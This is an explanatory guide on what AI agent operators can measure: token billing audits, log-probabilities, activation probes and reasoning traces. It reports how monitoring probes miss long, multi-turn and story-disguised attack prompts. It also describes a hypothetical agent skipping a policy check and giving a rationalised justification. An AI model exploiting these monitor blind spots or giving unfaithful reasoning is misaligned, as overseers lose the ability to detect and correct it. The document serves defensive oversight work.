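Templates can also remove text. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2, two open-weight reasoning models, drop any reasoning before the last user message. This makes sense in a conversation, where a user message usually starts a new question. But some harnesses insert user messages in the middle of a task, for example to deliver terminal output or report that a tool call could not be parsed. Each insertion silently deletes the reasoning the model had written up to that point.

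How often this happens depends on what the harness appends. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families by adding a tool result to a short conversation and checking whether the earlier tokens stayed the same. They did for all but Qwen3, whose template removed an empty reasoning block from the previous message. Changing one line fixed this. The test did not cover inserted user messages, which cause the deletions LMSYS describes.

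Engineers noticed the problem mainly in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring runs more likely. If the training program tokenises stored text again, it may adjust the weights for tokens the model never produced, which can make training unstable. The problem is smaller for operators who don't train models, but if they run logged text through the model again to recover log-probabilities or activations, the results may belong to a different token sequence. LMSYS notes that a token's probability can change dramatically when the tokens before it differ slightly, even if the weights are identical.

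The remedy is to save the token IDs when the model produces them. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has offered an option, `return_token_ids`, that makes each response include the IDs of the prompt (after the template is applied) and the reply. An integration for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can attach them to the spans in an OpenTelemetry log. At four bytes per ID, the IDs for a text of 8,000 tokens take up only 32 kilobytes.

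An operator can also use the IDs to check whether something rewrote the earlier conversation. The prompt of one call followed by its reply should exactly match the beginning of the next call's prompt. A strict comparison flags many harmless differences, so LMSYS's checking tool first compares the markers that separate messages and then the text between them. It allows differences in the model's own messages, where stray spaces and unclosed reasoning blocks are unavoidable, and treats any other difference as a bug.

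If a conversation has been changed, token IDs show which version the model received, though they can't undo the change. An API operator has them only if the provider returns them. Otherwise, the operator can estimate them by running its logged text through the model's public tokeniser, if there is one.

### What a token count supports

Token counts are reliable for budgeting. In the coffee machine refund, the harness calls the model four times and sends the whole conversation each time. If the four contexts contain 2,000, 2,300, 2,500 and 2,600 tokens, the shop pays for 9,400 input tokens, before any discount for repeated text. The agent came closest to the limit of its context window on the last call, with 2,600 tokens. A dashboard that shows only the total would make the agent look much closer to that limit than it was.

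Operators can also compare token counts over time, as long as the tokeniser and template stay the same. If the average number of tokens used to process a refund rises from 9,400 to 14,000 in a week, something has changed. The policy document may be longer, or the agent may be repeating its searches, but the count alone doesn't identify the cause.

Token counts are less reliable for comparing different models. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's tokeniser library, runs the same text through four OpenAI vocabularies. The oldest splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into five tokens, and another may split it differently. If a shop switches models and its token count rises by 20 per cent, the new tokeniser may simply be splitting text into smaller pieces. For the same reason, a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. The cost of a completed refund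 is a better basis for comparing the two models.

On a single model, the number of reasoning tokens tracks how much computation the model used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the energy needed to generate an answer grows roughly in proportion to its length. But the count is a poor measure of how hard the problem was or how useful the reasoning was, because reasoning traces contain false starts and repetition. An instruction to think in as many steps as possible can also lengthen a trace without improving the answer.

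### Auditing hidden reasoning tokens

Many providers charge for reasoning tokens without returning them, partly to protect their models from imitation. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the measured ratio of hidden to visible tokens for four OpenAI models: 38.71 for o1, 25.35 for o3, 46.33 for o3-mini and 25.03 for o4-mini. Even at the lowest ratio, 96 per cent of the output tokens were hidden. Newer models may have other ratios, and individual answers vary a great deal. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an o4-mini response to a maths problem that used 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning, or about eight hidden tokens for each visible one. An operator could roughly check the 326 visible tokens with a tokeniser, but would have only OpenAI's count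 for the other 2,624.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside auditor to check such a count without reading the reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning trace into blocks and calculates a fingerprint for every token from two embeddings, one for the token and one for its block. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the auditor chooses the model that produces them. The provider then hashes every fingerprint and keeps hashing the results together in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the auditor and can't change the fingerprints afterwards without changing the root.

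The auditor picks tokens at random and asks the provider for each token's fingerprint and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. If the auditor can recalculate the root from these, the token was in the original tree. For the 2,624 reasoning tokens in the o4-mini response, the provider would pad the tree to 4,096 entries, and each check would need 12 neighbouring hashes.

A provider could still fill the tree with fabricated tokens, so CoIn adds two small classifiers. One scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores how relevant the block is to the answer. Another model, the verifier, combines these scores into a verdict. Sun and colleagues tested the system on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, after adding several kinds of fabricated tokens. It detected an average of 94.7 per cent of the inflated traces when there were three fabricated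 tokens for every real one, but only 40.1 per cent when there was one for every ten real ones.

The 94.7 per cent figure is for bills with three fabricated tokens for every real one, which charge for four times the actual reasoning. A provider that wanted to avoid attention would presumably add fewer, so the figure should not be read as the chance of catching a modest overcharge. Honest providers can also fail the audit. When tested separately, the classifier that compares blocks with answers rejected about 12 per cent of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning contains passages that contribute nothing to the answer. The full procedure examines further blocks before it flags a provider, but some false alarms remain, and an honest provider would then have to disclose its reasoning to clear itself. The audit also requires the provider to agree to build the tree.

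PALACE, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, needs less help from the provider. It trains a small language model to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The version that did best on maths problems came within 33 per cent of the true length for 63.8 per cent of those problems and 88.4 per cent of general questions. In an earlier test by Sun and colleagues, simple networks using only basic features of each exchange were right less than half the time, so the content of a question and its answer carries information about how long the reasoning was.

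Estimates for a single bill are too rough to challenge a charge, since a provider could overstate the count by a quarter and often stay within the 33 per cent margin. Totals are more accurate because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For the version above, the error in the total was about 7 per cent on maths problems and 17 per cent on medical ones. All these results come from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs. To apply PALACE to a closed model, the auditor would need sample reasoning traces from the provider and some assurance that that model had produced them.

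### Misreporting the tokens of visible text

Even when the operator can read all of the output, the token count may be wrong, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model answers "Damascus" with two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider reports four tokens for the same word, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charges twice as much.

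Per-token pricing gives a provider an incentive to overreport tokens. Its cost depends on the tokens the model generated, but its revenue is the price per token multiplied by the number it reports, so the revenue from any extra reported tokens is profit. Competition can strengthen the incentive. A provider that cuts its price by 20 per cent and reports 25 per cent more tokens earns the same per answer, and the lower advertised price attracts customers. This argument shows that overreporting would be profitable, but it is not evidence that any particular provider does it.

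As a safeguard, providers could be required to publish the model's probabilities for each token. Customers could then challenge a sequence that the model was very unlikely to produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible sequence is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. A simple shortcut would let it overcharge by up to 11.2 per cent on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, without reporting an implausible sequence. That figure required settings that allow unusually varied output. With a stricter limit on unlikely tokens, the overcharge fell to 0.28 per cent.

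They prefer charging by the character. They prove that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that charge according to the characters in the text remove the incentive to misreport. Customers can count characters themselves. The provider's profit would vary between answers, because some text takes more tokens per character. The scheme wouldn't help with hidden reasoning, because customers can't count its characters either.

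Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a statistical audit for visible text. The auditor sends prompts to the provider and, for each answer, works out how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text. The difference between the reported number and this average is E. The auditor keeps a running score M, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

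Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ)

where λ is a small positive number that sets how strongly each answer counts. For an honest provider, the differences average zero, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor flags the provider when it does. If a provider added exactly one token to every answer and λ were 0.05, the score would grow by 5 per cent each time and pass 20 after 62 answers.

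In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the audit caught several kinds of misreporting within about 70 answers and kept false alarms below 5 per cent. It requires the model's next-token probabilities, which an auditor can calculate for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the provider would have to grant access. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider could defeat this audit, as well as CoIn and PALACE, because all three rely on evidence that the provider controls.

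### What a log-probability says

Log-probabilities carry more information about each token than a count does. If zᵢ is the logit, or score, of token i, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of pᵢ. Suppose the refund agent has to complete "This claim is" and has only three tokens to choose from: "approved" with a logit of 5, "denied" with 3 and "unclear" with 1. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the log-probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. A value near zero means that the model gave almost all the probability to that token.

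The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Long answers therefore score low even when every token is likely. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.36. The sum also applies to only one way of tokenising the answer. The probability of the text itself is the total probability of all the token sequences that spell it.

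An operator also needs to know at which stage the server calculated the figure. The sampler usually divides the logits by the temperature before it picks a token. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "approved" in the example rises from 0.867 to 0.982. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that a version of vLLM could not directly return these adjusted probabilities, so they wrote a patch to obtain them. They also compared vLLM with a training program that used the same weights. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. An alert threshold set for one serving program may therefore not work on another.

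These figures measure how likely a token is to come next in this context, not the probability that an answer is true. A false context can make a false statement very likely. If the note about the March refund belongs to a different customer, the model may give a probability of 0.99 to the words that repeat the error. Similarly, once a reasoning trace contains the conclusion that the claim is invalid, "denied" is very likely to come next, even if the reasoning was unsound.

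A true answer can also have a low probability, because the model divides probability among different wordings. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, rounding errors were enough to switch Richard Feynman's birthplace from "Queens, New York" to "New York City", both of which are correct. The two continuations must have been almost equally probable, so neither can have had much more than half the probability. An operator who treated that probability as confidence in the fact would have marked a correct answer as doubtful.

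Log-probabilities may still help to predict mistakes, but the operator has to measure how well they work on its own task. The shop could take 500 past decisions that its staff have checked, group them by the probability of "approved" or "denied", and count how many in each group were right. If 90 per cent of the decisions with a probability above 0.99 were correct, the shop would have a usable estimate for that group. It would need to repeat the check after any change to the model, the prompt or the serving program. It should also leave out tokens that guided decoding forced, such as a bracket that the grammar requires, because their probability is 1 once the server has ruled out everything else.

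Self-hosting operators can calculate log-probabilities for any token. Operators who use an API depend on the provider, which may be reluctant to release them because competitors can use them to learn about the model. OpenAI lets customers request them for output text, but this may not apply to every model it sells. The log-probabilities field is empty in the o4-mini response that Wang and colleagues reproduce, which could mean that the model doesn't return them or that nobody requested them. An operator can check by requesting log-probabilities from the exact model version it uses. The response will show whether the values cover every output token and how many alternatives come with each. If the API hides the reasoning, the operator should expect values for the final answer at most, which made up 326 of the 2,950 tokens in the o4-mini example.

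## What can be measured inside the model while it runs?

The model computes log-probabilities in the last step of a long calculation. Earlier steps produce activations, which the serving program normally overwrites almost at once. An operator who controls the machine can save them and look for information that never reaches the output. For example, the shop might want to know whether the activations reveal that a customer is trying to talk the refund agent out of checking the policy.

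### Where activations arise

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token ID. This vector is the first value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. In a typical layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, then a small network processes each position separately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) explains that the residual stream at the first layer encodes little more than the current token. At the last layer, multiplying the stream by a fixed matrix gives the logits. The layers in between add whatever the model works out from the context.

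Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at the word "refund" in the shop's system prompt can't depend on the customer's message, which comes later, but the activation at the message's last token can depend on everything before it. A saved activation is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator also records the token IDs, the position and the layer.

### Capturing activations on the operator's own machine

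Each activation in Qwen3-8B takes about 8 kilobytes (4,096 numbers of two bytes each). The last call in the coffee machine refund has a context of 2,600 tokens, so saving the activations from four layers for every token takes 85 megabytes. If the harness only appended to the context, these activations also cover the prompts of the earlier calls. A thousand such refunds a day would produce 85 gigabytes. An operator who already knows which property to look for can calculate a score for it during the run and store only the score.

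Capturing activations also slows the server. The vLLM feature that Schmitt-Ulms describes came with a simple example program that writes activations to disk, and the server has to wait for each write. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports that this feature slowed prompt processing by 20 per cent with one request at a time and by 42 per cent with batches of 32. ProjectDMX develops a competing tool, DMI-Lib, which slowed the same work by 14 and 3 per cent respectively.

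*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, which avoids most of the waiting. The operator can insert a hook, a small extra operation, at any point in the model's code. When the calculation reaches the hook, the graphics processor copies the activation into a reserved part of its own memory and continues. A separate program then moves the copies to the main processor. In their tests, DMI-Lib slowed the model by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent when it processed stored batches and by about 6 per cent on average when it served moderate live traffic.

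If the model produces activations faster than the connection between the two processors can carry them, the operator must either slow the model or drop the records of some requests. An operator who drops records should log which ones are missing, since the gaps will fall mainly in busy periods.

Hooks can also alter the output. On a small Qwen3 model at 16-bit precision, most of the hooks left the output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on two of the vectors used in attention changed it. These hooks stop the compiler from merging neighbouring operations, which changes the rounding. An operator who compares stored answers to detect changes in the model should therefore use the same hooks in both runs. Attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, are unavailable without further work because the fast attention kernels never write them to memory.

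Operators can also record activations from much larger models. *vLLM-Lens* introduces a plug-in of the same name that can save activations for generated text as well as prompts. Saving one layer's activations made a 30-billion-parameter model about 20 per cent slower. On Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, the plug-in ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations in about four and a half minutes, using four machines with four graphics processors each.

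### What API operators receive

An operator who uses a model through an API receives no activations. The provider can run probes on the operator's requests without returning the scores. Google runs probes in some versions of its Gemini models. An operator whose request triggers one would presumably notice only the effect, such as a refusal.

Developers publish selected findings about their models' activations in research papers and in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. These findings come from prompts and conversations that the developer chose. They may show that a model can represent a concept, but they don't show what happened inside the model when it processed order 4417. Outsiders can try a published method on an open model, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with the technique of Gurnee and colleagues, but the results apply only to that model.

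### Training a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one for the refund agent, the shop's staff could mark which of 1,000 past messages try to get the agent to skip the policy check. They would use 600 messages for training, 200 for choosing a threshold and 200 for a final test. They would then run every message through the model and save the activation from a middle layer at the last token.

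A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. Its score is

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that activations had only three numbers and that training had produced w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and b = −1.0. For a message with h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the calculation is

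w·h + b = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 1.0 = 0.6

and the score is sigmoid(0.6) = 0.65. A second message, with h = (0.5, 1.0, 1.5), gives −1.2 and a score of 0.23.

Training starts with arbitrary values for w and b and repeatedly changes them in whatever direction lowers the average penalty over the 600 messages. The penalty for the first message is −ln(0.65) = 0.43 if the staff labelled it as an attempt, and −ln(0.35) = 1.05 if they labelled it as harmless. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

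The shop then picks a threshold using the second set of messages. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the first message in the example, and 0.7 would flag neither. The right choice depends on how the shop weighs a missed attempt against a false alarm.

The operator uses the last 200 messages to measure the probe's error rates. If 40 of them are attempts and the probe flags 34, it misses 15 per cent of attempts. If it also flags 8 of the 160 harmless messages, its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, and false alarms could still far outnumber real attempts if attempts are rare. Because the test includes only 40 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 71 to 93 per cent.

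The probe has to be tested on messages that were not used to train it or to choose its threshold. These messages should also vary as real messages do. If most of the labelled attempts came from one group of customers who wrote in Spanish, the probe might only have learned to detect Spanish, and a test set drawn from the same messages would not reveal this.

The same steps work for any property that people can label, including the persona an agent adopts.

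### When the input differs from the training data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to help with cyberattacks. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs. They trained the probes on middle-layer activations from 3,175 prompts and tested them on several kinds of input that differed from the training data. The long test prompts combined a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

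The table shows the percentage of attacks that each method missed and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless long prompts it flagged. "Disguised attacks" are requests that another model rewrote as part of a story.

| Method | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Disguised attacks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 0.5 |
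| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 | 1.17 |
| Rolling-means probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 0.7 |

The linear probe caught most short attacks and almost no long ones. It calculates w·h for every token and takes the average, so harmless text dilutes the attack. Suppose each attack token scores +4 and each harmless token scores −2. A message with 50 of each averages +1. If the same 50 attack tokens sit among 900,000 harmless ones, the average is −1.9997, almost the same as the −2 for a prompt with no attack. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still missed 88 per cent of long attacks unless it was trained on long prompts, which took 22 times as much compute.

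The linear probe's training settings may also have hurt its results. On a separate collection of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe did much worse than an earlier linear classifier, and they attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. Poor settings alone would not explain why the probe missed 99 per cent of long attacks but only 14 per cent of short ones.

The rolling-means probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the attack. But longer prompts have more windows, and so more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless window had a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the probe, independently of the others, the probe would flag about 2.6 per cent of harmless 2,600-token prompts and almost all harmless 900,000-token prompts. The rolling-means probe had a low false-alarm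 rate in the test, but a related design that uses the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

The rolling-means probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and 42 per cent of the disguised ones. Its training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks.

Probes cost far less to run than a language model acting as a classifier, because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues put the difference at more than 10,000 times. They also combined the two methods by accepting the probe's very high and very low scores and sending the uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash received 8 per cent of prompts, the combination had a lower overall error than either method alone. A cheaper combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and still had a lower error. The error bars were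 wide in both cases.

These tests covered prompts and did not examine whether a probe could flag an agent's run partway through. A long agent run is likely to be at least as difficult. Its context grows with every tool result, like the long prompts, and a problem may develop over many steps, as in the multi-turn attacks. It also contains the model's own reasoning and tool calls, which are absent from the training data of a probe trained on customers' messages. The error rate that the shop measured on held-out short messages could therefore greatly underestimate the error rate at the fortieth step of a run.

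The shop would need to label complete runs from its own agent and report the error rates separately for short and long ones. Kramár and colleagues placed the harmful request at the beginning of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository. The shop could similarly plant a fault at different steps, from early to late, to see where the probe stops detecting it.

### Reading statements from activations

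A single score can't represent who did what. If the note about the March refund belongs to another customer, the shop needs to know which person the model has connected with the refund. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces probes that extract such connections as short statements, for example that Greg works as a nurse.

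They used Tulu-2-13b, an open model with 40 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. The first step of their method identifies what individual words refer to. For each country in a fixed list, they averaged the activations at tokens that referred to it and subtracted the average for all the countries to get a direction for that country. The probe compares a new activation with every direction and reports the best match, or nothing if all the matches are weak. Other probes do the same for names, foods and occupations.

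The next step matches each country, food and occupation with a person. Feng and colleagues had evidence that activations for connected words share a component. If Greg is the nurse, for example, "Greg" and "nurse" share a component that "Laura" and "nurse" don't. To isolate this component, they took texts about two people and adjusted the activations until the model could only guess which person went with which country. They then calculated which small changes would restore the right answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the connection. The probe assigns each attribute to the person whose activation is most similar within those dimensions.

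Each test text contained six facts about two people. The training texts used simple sentences from a template, and the harder test texts were short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. Feng and colleagues counted how often the probe got all six facts right. They also used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct statements by the number of distinct statements across the probe's list and the true list. A probe that gets five facts right and one wrong scores 5/7, or 0.71.

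| Texts | All six right, probe | All six right, asking the model | Jaccard index, probe | Jaccard index, asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

On ordinary texts, asking the model questions worked at least as well as using probes. The probes had an advantage when the model gave wrong answers. When Feng and colleagues added the instruction "Always answer the opposite" to the short stories, the model's answers were completely right for 4 per cent of them, while the probe stayed at 55 per cent. They also trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the Spanish stories wrongly. Its answers had a Jaccard index of zero, compared with 0.68 for the probe. Sisodia reports that the probes came "within 10%" of prompting on such adversarial inputs, but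 Feng and colleagues report that figure for ordinary inputs.

A model has to keep the right answer available in some form to give the opposite one, so it isn't surprising that the probe could still find it. The probe reads the content of the text, which may be false, a weakness it shares with log-probabilities. The method also covers only words on its lists, which had 14 to 60 entries each. Feng and colleagues found the similarity scores too noisy for texts about more than two people.

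An agent's situation also changes as it works. Order 4417 is unpaid before the call to `issue_refund` and paid afterwards. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined texts in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. It trained 100 probes, one for each object, on Llama-3.1-70B, and found that the activation at the final token did not consistently represent the contents of all the boxes. The last activation in an agent's run may therefore not hold a summary of the task so far.

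The experiment also shows how high accuracy can mislead. If each of the seven boxes holds three objects, a probe that always predicts "not in this box" is right for 18 of the 21 objects, or 86 per cent, without using anything from the activation. An operator should compare any probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

### Searching without labelled examples

Probes find only the properties that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns recurring patterns in activations without needing labels. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then approximately rebuilds the original activation from them. Training penalises the rebuilding error and the number or size of active features, so most features are zero for any one token. A 4,096-number activation might become 65,000 features, of which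 50 are active.

Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly, for example "complaints about damaged goods". The name is a hypothesis, because the feature may also respond to other texts that nobody checked. The activation rebuilt from the features is also approximate, and the missing part could contain the property the operator is looking for. A feature used as an alarm needs the same test on labelled examples as a probe.

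Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, uses the model's own vocabulary as the labels. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later position) / ∂h(this layer)

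Multiplying an activation by J estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step then turns this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the highest-scoring tokens.

Their main subject was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they gave another Claude model, Opus 4.5, the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In another case, the readings identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is text meant to slip instructions to the model. An operator could use such a reading after an agent fetches a web page.

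The standard form of the lens covers only words that are single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. The part of an activation that the lens can express in a short list of words never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe may detect information that has no effect on the model's answer. When an agent refuses a refund, the customer's message is in its context, so the wording affects the activations whether or not the refusal depends on it. A probe with 99 per cent accuracy could be detecting one of these effects, so its accuracy can't establish why the agent refused.

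Researchers usually test whether an activation affects behaviour by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component and left the rest alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

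They repeated this with 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step. The swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The results also suggest that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number, because swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the numbers. If the "spider" component had simply contained the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

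Another of their experiments supports the objection. They gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks on each of eight passages. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings in every task. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the text in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The lens reading was equally correct in every task, but changing it affected only some of them.

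The lens can also miss information that the model has. In a test with passages of fixed line width, the model broke its lines at about the right place, although no character count appeared in the readings. It must have had some information about line length in a form that the lens didn't pick up. An operator therefore can't treat an empty reading as proof that the model lacks the information.

Feng and colleagues tested their 50 dimensions in a similar way, using texts about three people. Swapping these dimensions between two people made the model match each with the other's country, while swapping randomly chosen dimensions did not. Yet on the same texts, their similarity scores did not reliably distinguish the second person from the third. So a probe may not read a part of the activation accurately, even when there is evidence that the part affects the answer.

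A self-hosting operator can run such tests on its own agent. Both vLLM-Lens and *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), another plug-in, can change activations as well as record them. Suppose that the shop's probe flags a message as an attempt to avoid the policy check, and the agent refuses the refund. The shop can replay the request with the probe's direction removed from the activation:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

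In the three-number example, removing the probe's direction changes h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) to h′ = (1.14, −1.29, 1.07). The product w·h′ is zero, so the probe's score falls from 0.65 to sigmoid(−1.0) = 0.27. With the payment tool disconnected, the shop would replay the request many times unchanged, many times with the probe's direction removed, and many times with a random direction removed, changing h by the same amount. If the agent refuses in 80 of 100 unchanged replays, 35 of 100 with the probe's direction removed, and 79 of 100 with the random direction removed, the probe's direction very likely contributes to the refusals.

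A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Gurnee and colleagues split each representation of an unstated step, such as the spider, into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the lens part at later layers, the second figure fell to 6 per cent. If the shop removed one direction and the agent kept refusing, a later layer might have rebuilt what was removed.

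Positive results are uncertain too, because an edited activation may be one that no real text would produce, and the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary requests. Stronger edits make this more likely. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. It isn't clear how strong an edit can be before it creates an effect that wasn't already there. The swaps worked worst for number words, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

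The shop can use a probe as an alarm without resolving these questions, because an alarm only has to be right often enough on the inputs it receives. To tell the customer why the agent refused her refund, the shop needs the replays, and even those show only that one direction made a refusal more likely.

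## Do a model's written reasoning and self-reports show what it is doing?

An operator needs access to the machine and a trained probe to read activations, but can read a reasoning trace as ordinary text. If the refund agent writes that the customer sounds upset and that it will skip the policy check, the shop's staff can see the problem without a classifier. The shop can also ask the agent how confident it is in a decision or how far it has got with a task. But the model generates its reasoning and self-reports in the same way as any other output, so the operator has to find out how often they are right.

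### What providers return

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's developer documentation, states that the text an API customer receives is "never the raw chain of thought". A second model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and Claude does not receive the summary. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the API returns an empty block unless the operator requests the summary. Each block also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness must send back unchanged with the next tool result. Several recent models may refuse prompts that try to elicit the internal reasoning in the answer.

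OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. According to OpenAI's guide, written for GPT-5.5, operators have to opt in to summaries and may first need to verify their organisation. Summaries are also off by default for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Who serves the model | Reasoning text by default | Reasoning text on request | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
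| Anthropic | None on newer models, a summary on older ones | Summary; short progress updates between tool calls (in beta) | In every reasoning block |
| OpenAI | None | Summary | On request |
| Google | None | Summary | In every reasoning block |
| The operator, with open weights | Full text | Full text | Not needed |

Reasoning text can be missing for several reasons. Claude may skip reasoning on a simple request, and the response then has no reasoning block. A Gemini block without a summary may mean that summaries were off or that the model reasoned too little to summarise. An operator who logs the display setting and the number of reasoning tokens with each response can usually tell these cases apart.

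Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but customers have no original to compare them with. If a summary left out a line about the March refund, the shop couldn't know. Summaries can also include ideas that the model dropped. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the question is "What is the capital of France?" The summary mentions adding a hint of the city's history, art and culture, but the answer is one plain sentence naming Paris.

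An operator who runs an open-weight model can log its whole reasoning trace. Some operators who use an open-weight model through another company's API can too. For example, OpenAI asks companies that serve gpt-oss through a common type of interface to return the raw reasoning in a separate field unless the customer excludes it.

### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

Suppose the shop has the full trace, and it reads: "The tank arrived cracked. The policy covers damage in transit. I will issue the refund." The trace is faithful if these considerations led to the refund. But the agent might have issued the refund because the customer sounded angry, and produced the policy argument to justify it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret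 a model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

They also measure legibility, whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both contribute to monitorability, whether a monitor (a person or another model) can use the trace to detect a particular kind of behaviour. The trace about the cracked tank would score well on legibility and coverage even if the customer's tone had determined the decision. A rambling trace with gaps could still be monitorable if the agent wrote in it that it was going to skip the policy check.

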